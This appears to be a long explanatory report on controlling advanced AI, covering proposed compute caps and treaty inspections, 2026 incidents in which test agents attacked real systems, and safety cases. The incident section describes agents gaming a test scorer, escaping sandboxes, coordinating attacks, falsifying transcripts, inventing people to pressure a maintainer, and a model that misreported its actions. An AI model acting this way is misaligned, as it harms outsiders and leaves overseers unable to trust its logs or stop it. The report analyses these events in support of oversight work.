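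Aguirre accepts that waiting would delay cures, but he expects the loss to be small because controllable "Tool AI" could deliver most of the benefits. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4. He also argues that waiting is the safer mistake, since almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later, though people who died in the meantime would not.

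Whether to delay superintelligence depends partly on how many lives it would save. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that building it now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that twenty years of research would reduce this to 1%. Waiting then saves, on average, nine of every hundred people alive today. But about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so around fifteen in a hundred would die during the wait. Someone who counts only people now alive should go ahead if superintelligence would have saved more than nine of those fifteen, and wait if it would have saved fewer. Waiting is also better if future generations count. The case for a prohibition is therefore strongest for people who care about the distant future and doubt that superintelligence would quickly end disease.

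Some researchers think a pause of a few years would be enough if AI systems did most of the safety research. Scher and colleagues concede that a very cautious developer might succeed this way, but call it an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too untrustworthy to rely on. The prohibition they propose could last for decades.

### Aguirre's tiers

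Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and runs FLI, published *Keep the Future Human* seven months before the statement. In it, he proposes graduated rules based on the same principle. He considers a system most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would require stronger guarantees as a system gains more of these traits.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or could do so after easy changes. It has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks its developers did not deliberately train it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. He classes a self-driving car as autonomous but not general, AlphaFold as intelligent only in a narrow field, and GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert.

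| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, with proof of controllability, alignment, security and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
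| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only an international agreement could lift the RT-4 prohibition. While legislatures work on the other measures, Aguirre would also have the law treat building or running a system strong in all three properties as abnormally dangerous, like transporting explosives. Its developers would owe compensation for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing an approved auditor or agency that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

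This design puts little burden on a company that makes a narrow medical tool and a heavy burden on one that builds a general agent. Its weak point is sorting systems into tiers, because RT-3 requires approval before training, when nobody can reliably predict what abilities a model will have. Aguirre also warns that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others. When he wrote, he could still treat systems strong in all three as a future prospect. Models that complete software tasks that take a person a working week would arguably belong in RT-3 already, so applying his tiers today would require licenses for products on sale.

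The compute caps are meant to cover systems that the sorting misses. Aguirre counts compute more strictly than most regulators do. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total includes the compute used to train the large one. Otherwise, a company could easily build a forbidden model, copy its abilities into a permitted one and sell only the copy.

### The treaty's limits on training, chips and research

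Rules in one country would leave others free to continue development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, companies elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft treaty therefore starts with those two countries and aims to include the rest of the world. The two governments would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and adjust the limits.

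The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors can then establish a violation by measuring the computing used, without proving what the developer intended or what the model can do.

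The treaty would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. This limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because so many large models are already in circulation. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

A developer would have to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and give inspectors all the code and supervised access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an official list. The approval requirement contradicts the commentary, which describes runs of this size as requiring reporting but not approval. Exceptions could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

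To enforce this, governments would track AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered building open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to find their clusters and move them into such buildings. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

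New chips are easier to track. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them. The draft would require tracking each chip from the factory to its registered building and would normally bar sales to countries outside the treaty. Taiwan, which most states don't recognize, would need a special arrangement like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections.

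The treaty's most intrusive provisions concern research. Limits on computing do little if training methods keep getting more efficient, and the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict work on more efficient training, on training spread over many sites, on new kinds of AI beyond machine learning, and on better AI chips. An official body would decide which work to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research.

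Scher and colleagues think governments could police the limits on research because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and be stationed inside some organizations. This is a heavy burden on people who have broken no law, and a small group with ordinary computers might still escape notice. The limits also make it harder to meet the conditions for ending the treaty. Alignment researchers would have to show that their methods work on superintelligence while studying only much weaker systems, and Scher and colleagues themselves consider it very dangerous to extrapolate in this way.

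### Inspections and responses to violators

A government that suspected a hidden project could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to an undeclared site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such visits a year. Informants and their families could claim asylum abroad.

Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but change the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Their draft instead requires its Executive Council to approve an inspection unanimously. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies when it most needed inspectors.

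Members would first respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a member or an outsider, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and air strikes on data centers. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, stop when the threat had ended and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. This is deterrence by sabotage again, with agreed triggers and a review afterwards. The draft appeals to the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter, but many lawyers deny that this right covers a threat that isn't imminent. Nuclear-armed states that never joined would have no reason to follow other states' promise not to retaliate.

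Leaving the treaty would take 12 months, during which a country would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bombs despite sanctions.

They acknowledge that governments don't yet want such an agreement and propose reaching it in stages, starting with joint declarations and hotlines. These first steps are closer than a full treaty to what the United States and China have since begun to discuss. A British bill would require ministers to seek a treaty.

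### What a data center would have to show

Under the treaty, a company using 10,000 H100s to run an existing chatbot would have to show that it is not training a new model. At realistic speeds, its chips could pass the 10^24 limit in about 28 hours, so annual visits would be too infrequent to verify this.

The company first registers the building, the serial numbers of the chips and how it has connected them. Inspectors count the chips and compare the total with Nvidia's sales records. They also monitor electricity use. The chips alone draw about seven megawatts, which would reveal an unregistered hall of the same size, but a power meter can't by itself show what the chips are computing.

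The wiring is more informative, because chips training one model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering customers' questions requires far less data exchange. Inspectors could make the company install slow connections between groups of chips. With the methods of 2025, the company could then run its chatbot but not train a large model.

The company also keeps a log of its work. Inspectors pick entries at random, run the same calculations on equipment they trust and compare the results. A forbidden run spread over a month would need only 4% of the center's capacity, so the company could hide one in a log that was 95% accurate. But if 4% of the entries were false, inspectors who checked 100 at random would catch at least one of them about 98% of the time, assuming that the company can't guess which entries they will pick and that a false entry gives a different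 result when they rerun it.

If the inspectors remain unsure, the company must switch the chips off, and the inspectors check that they stay off. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, as the maker of a new drug does.

All these checks distinguish training from use, but they are much worse at distinguishing harmless use from dangerous use, such as having an existing model design a better one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder with every year of delay. METR's 2026 finding that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that the period when monitoring was easier is ending.

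### How ready the hardware is

Having the chips do the reporting would be cheaper and less intrusive, and Aguirre describes several ways to do it. A chip could sign messages with a secret cryptographic key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the source of the query. Chips could connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. They could also stop after a set number of operations until an authority renewed their permission.

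Phones already use similar locks against thieves, and Aguirre believes current AI chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more cautious because they expect the chips' owner to be a government, which could search the chips for flaws in a laboratory or refuse to install new software. They adopt an earlier estimate that good protection against states that would face serious consequences if caught would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen little progress in the year after it appeared. Adding the protection to existing chips might take another one or two years, and replacing them with new chips about four. Until then, they would rely on inspectors in the building.

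Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Locks that a company could break only by committing a crime might be good enough for a national licensing law. Two rival governments cannot yet use them as a substitute for physical access to the chips, which requires knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those chips would probably be the last to receive new software.

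### Smaller and more efficient training

The smaller a cluster, the harder it is to find and the longer it takes to do anything forbidden. The figures in the draft treaty allow a comparison:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
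| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Difficult |

Inspectors might well miss a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which would pass the prohibited level in 12 days. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, so passing it would not in itself be a disaster. The same cluster would need about three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The gap between the limit and the dangerous level gives inspectors time to find cheaters, which is the best argument for a limit that looks very low compared with the models already on sale.

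Better methods would shorten that distance, but progress on them is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven in one step, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could come with little warning, and a government that made it in secret would have no reason to report it.

A developer might also divide the work among a hundred small sites linked over the internet. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast connections or work together on a task. It would still be hard to detect, because each site would look like a hobbyist's. A developer might also train an existing model further in several steps, each just under 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit for a single run. Aguirre's method of counting would add the steps together, so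 the total would show what the developer had done, provided the developer reported each step honestly.

Scher and colleagues would lower their limits as methods improve. Aguirre would do the same, and he accepts that his caps may eventually stop being useful. Each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under inspection and outlaw some work that had been legal the year before. Scher and colleagues prefer to restrict research early because they doubt that any tolerable inspection system could survive more than a few years of such reductions.

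## The 2026 breaches by AI agents and what they show about developers' control

The proposals of 2025 treated loss of control mainly as a danger from future systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents in their own tests had acted against real companies or people. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders. The incidents are the best evidence so far on whether developers control their systems and notice when control fails. Sponsors of bills in Congress have since cited them.

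### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal services. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an experimental model that it never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The company was testing both models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but had intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

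OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to its offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test communicated on an improvised message board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

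The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked. In an early account, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking through Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. METR's researchers found that the agents could already produce the answers. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the required answer without solving them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to reject any answer they hadn't reached by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

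OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that came up on the message board during the attack were among those 198.

Some agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted the word "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the log showed a different command from the one they had run. Logs like these would be a large part of any developer's evidence of control, so whoever judged that evidence would first have to establish that the agents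 hadn't altered it.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, and the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On July 5, another alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

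The attack itself did not trigger any alarm that led OpenAI to act. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, nine days after they had first entered Hugging Face's production systems, and told the public on July 21.

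For those nine days, OpenAI did not control the agents and did not realize this. It argues that it already had the right tool, because it was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many other settings, though not in these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the estimate comes from a test that OpenAI ran itself after the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the responders let the run continue.

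The account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI. METR's researchers examined the agents' behavior over a period that OpenAI set, and the scope of their review did not include the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the METR report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The timeline is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures.

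### Anthropic, Medicare and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest of the six dated from April. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

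Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open, so they reached real systems without breaking out of a sealed environment. Three models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected it but then decided they were not, partly because it reasoned that the date on the computers, 2026, must be fake. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal test model, broke into its target and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

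An OpenAI agent reached restricted files through the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). There was no sign that the files included patient records.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its case involved no escape. It had also turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in late July. Ten of them included unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, with 19 such actions in all. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

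Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent: some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI noticed on July 28, three days after the behavior began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

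Anthropic went three months or more without noticing, which is closer to the norm than AISI's three days. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, has collected 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) gives a median of 70 days between the first action and disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. The collection can't show how common such behavior is, because it leaves out incidents that operators missed or didn't disclose.

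### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family. But on July 29, they found another version still running.

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its findings on August 26. Under its tightened procedures, staff should respond to the most severe alerts by stopping the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on July 23 and paused some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic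 AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

OpenAI soon had to use its new arrangements when, on September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in July. Stopping the run still took far longer than 30 minutes, although OpenAI may not have put this alert in the most severe class.

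OpenAI then paused for a second time, for 11 days, this time covering training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. During the pause, it had agents try to break out of its own research environments. They found several new ways to do so, which the company blocked before restarting on October 1. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

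On October 22, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood described a pilot review from earlier in the year that had also found weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

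In late September, the company also cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond what its users had authorized and didn't always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". She described its greater persistence on difficult tasks as a trade-off, because customers want persistence but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been persistent.

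OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra was costly because the model was finished, and it shows that a developer can put safety test results ahead of a launch date. But OpenAI chose the safety standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders can't tell how far Astra fell short of the standard or whether the standard was strict enough.

### Bad tests or weakening control

One interpretation is that the companies ran powerful models in badly secured tests. The security advisory firm IANS expresses this view in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. If so, incidents should become rare once developers seal their test environments, monitor them and stop setting impossible tasks, even if models keep getting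 more capable.

There is good evidence for this. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the task. The newest of Anthropic's three models behaved best, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three unplanned cases.

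The other interpretation is that control weakens as models become more capable. One of the three METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. If so, newer models should break the rules more often than older ones in the same test, and each repair should hold only until agents find another gap.

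AISI's simulated tests fit the first of these predictions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, in 29.2%. Astra sometimes continued after AISI had told it that the targets were off limits. But AISI had removed the usual safeguards, it ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, and the models may have realized that the attacks were simulated. Completing an attack also takes skill, so the rate could rise without any model becoming less obedient. That would still be a problem for control, since an equally disobedient model does more damage if it is better at attacking.

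The early July repairs lasted about a day after testing resumed, and agents found further gaps in September, which fits the second prediction. Misconfiguration explains only part of the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that agents probed off-limits systems more and more often during a training run that contributed to the experimental model, and that the training had rewarded them for it. In some of AISI's runs, agents acted against outsiders even though they had the instructions to complete the task properly.

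The two explanations overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The same access became dangerous because the models improved. People still disagree about whether security can keep pace with the models, and a few months of incidents can't settle that. It would help to run each new model through the same well-designed test, with its normal safeguards on, and publish the results. METR also wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training caused the behavior and whether the planned fixes would remove it. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

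Several of these cases probably meet the European definition of loss of control, because people could not reliably direct the agents. They don't meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, though, because the operators regained control within hours or days of noticing.

None of these systems was a superintelligence. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, and they got in each other's way. Anthropic's agents used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and a volunteer's caution was enough to defeat AISI's agents. Their clumsiness also helped people catch them. OpenAI's agents crashed an internal service, and AISI's produced traffic that stood out. A more capable system might make neither mistake, so the fact that people stopped these agents quickly is weak evidence that people could stop a superintelligence.

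## Safety cases: what a demonstration of control would contain

On September 28, 2026, eight days after one of its agents got out of a training run and reached a public chatbot, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that companies write in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

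### What OpenAI would show, and to whom

The documentation would cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if a badly designed task rewards cheating, so OpenAI wants people and AI agents to check the tasks and fix faulty ones. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognizes when it is being tested, and set thresholds that would block the run.

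To test containment, staff would instruct saved copies of the model to attack the sandbox (the sealed computing environment in which it trains) and every service it could reach from there. They would store the agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them. This prevents later edits, but if an agent falsifies an entry while writing it, as some did in July, the storage will preserve the false version.

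The monitoring system should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehavior, and a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The automatic pause deals with alerts that nobody reads, but it would not have helped on June 27, when OpenAI's staff read the alert and let the run continue.

A member of another team would then write a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team would have to reply. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the case would next go to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could stop the run. Internal oversight bodies could read the case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. If someone discovered a flaw that might invalidate the case, OpenAI would start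 a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines are voluntary. They cover only reinforcement learning, so using the finished model, inside or outside the company, requires separate evidence. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them, so it had not yet settled how much risk would require a reviewer to refuse. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count an escape attempt as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. He thinks full compliance would put developers far ahead of current practice but would still not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

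By November, OpenAI had extended the approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement the safety cases. One of them, the nonprofit Apollo Research, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The assessors can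 test OpenAI's evidence, but they can't stop a run.

Governments have not taken over judging safety cases either. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, but says the institute does not seek to impose requirements.

### Where the method comes from

Britain required offshore oil operators to produce safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry concluded that following a rulebook was not enough, and that each operator should have to make a written argument that its own installation was safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A safety case for a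 model in a sealed data center is therefore little evidence that the same model would be safe with access to customers' email.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sets out how AI developers might write a safety case. The developer describes the system it wants to run, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It then defends its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the weights. Next, it divides the system into parts and argues that each is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes. Finally, it considers how the parts might cause one together. This last step is easy to neglect, but it was the one that mattered in July, because OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries on a message board.

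Three months later, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) added a regulator that would set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster. The developer would have to show that its activities stay below these limits, such as an illustrative 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states the duty in less numerical terms. Developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

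A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing the opposite side, with about as much expert effort, and that regulators hear both. OpenAI's dissent is a less demanding version of this, but it is weaker because a colleague writes it rather than an independent expert.

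### Inability, containment and trust

A developer can argue that its model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. Testers first identify plans the model or its users might follow to cause one, then design tasks that those plans would require. The developer trains the model on these tasks. If the model still fails at them, it probably cannot carry out the plans either. The argument depends on the testers having thought of the important plans, and on nobody later building software around the model that makes it more capable.

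This argument is the easiest to check, but developers can make it less and less often as AI improves. Each new model can do some of the tasks that its predecessor failed, and eventually testers run out of dangerous tasks that the models can't do. That has already happened in some fields. After July 2026, no developer could seriously claim that its best agents were unable to break into a company. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's Astra models might have reached the highest risk level on its cybersecurity scale.

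The developer can argue instead that safeguards would contain a dangerous model. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument, using "control" in a narrower sense than usual. Its main strength is that it assumes the worst about the model, so nobody has to know the model's goals. But the testers who attack the safeguards have to find nearly every weakness the model could find, which becomes harder to claim as models become better at hacking than their testers. Using other models as testers helps, provided that they use their full abilities.

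If a model could defeat its safeguards, the developer's remaining option is to argue that it won't because its behavior is trustworthy. The developer tests the model in many situations and claims that it will behave the same way in use. This claim can fail if the model meets rare situations that never came up in testing, or if it behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that ruling out the second possibility would probably require fundamental advances in research. If people could establish that some AI systems were trustworthy, they might later rely on those systems to judge others that are too complex for people to judge. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments on whether they were usable soon, strong, and applicable to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

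Wasil and colleagues hoped that looking inside a model would help where its behavior is ambiguous. They suggest a test in which a developer receives, for example, 100 models that behave identically in a set of situations, though some have secretly learned to disobey when nobody is paying attention. The developer would have to identify those models from their internal workings alone. In 2024, the researchers knew of no work of this kind that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. OpenAI now routinely runs detectors on the internal activity of its frontier models for every word fragment they produce, but it is much harder to show that a detector would catch a model deliberately hiding something.

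### A small safety case

Suppose that a developer wants to continue a training run for 30 days in a data center with no internet connection. Its top claim is that there is less than a 0.1% chance of the model causing serious harm outside the data center during that time. A simple case might rest on four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | Strong models attack the sandbox for weeks and find no way out | The attackers are as capable as the model will be on day 30 | A new route out, or a jump in ability during the run |
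| If it gets out, monitors raise an alarm before it does harm | Replays of past escapes, and staged new ones | The next escape will leave similar traces | One staged escape that the monitors miss |
| Staff can then stop it | Timed drills | Every copy runs on the developer's machines | A copy elsewhere, or staff who see the alarm and let the run continue |
| Training has not taught it to evade control | A review of what the training rewarded, and behavioral tests | It behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it | Better behavior in recognized tests, or rewards for breaking rules |

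OpenAI has published some evidence for sub-claims like these. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack, its new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This is useful evidence about similar attacks but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, because OpenAI had studied the July attack closely while improving its monitoring. The September escape is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The system caught it quickly, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later.

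Stopping the run took much longer. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the remaining delay is the time people take to decide. A drill would therefore have to test both how fast the switch works and whether staff give the order when a costly run is at stake.

Apollo's assessment addresses the last sub-claim. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer, whether strong tests can provoke them into doing so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. These are good questions for a safety case because the answer to each could reflect badly on the developer.

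The developer then has to combine the sub-claims, and the case can look far stronger than it is if the developer wrongly assumes that safeguards fail independently. Suppose that the sandbox, the monitors and the staff each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million, well within the 0.1% limit. But a model capable of escaping the sandbox may also be capable of evading the monitors. If half the models that escape also evade the monitors, and staff can't stop an escape that the monitors miss, the risk is 1 in 200, five times the limit. The developer would need evidence about how its safeguards perform against a model that has already beaten one of them, which is hard to get because such models are rare.

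### What clean tests can establish

If a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate to be the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. This value, called the 95% upper bound, is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

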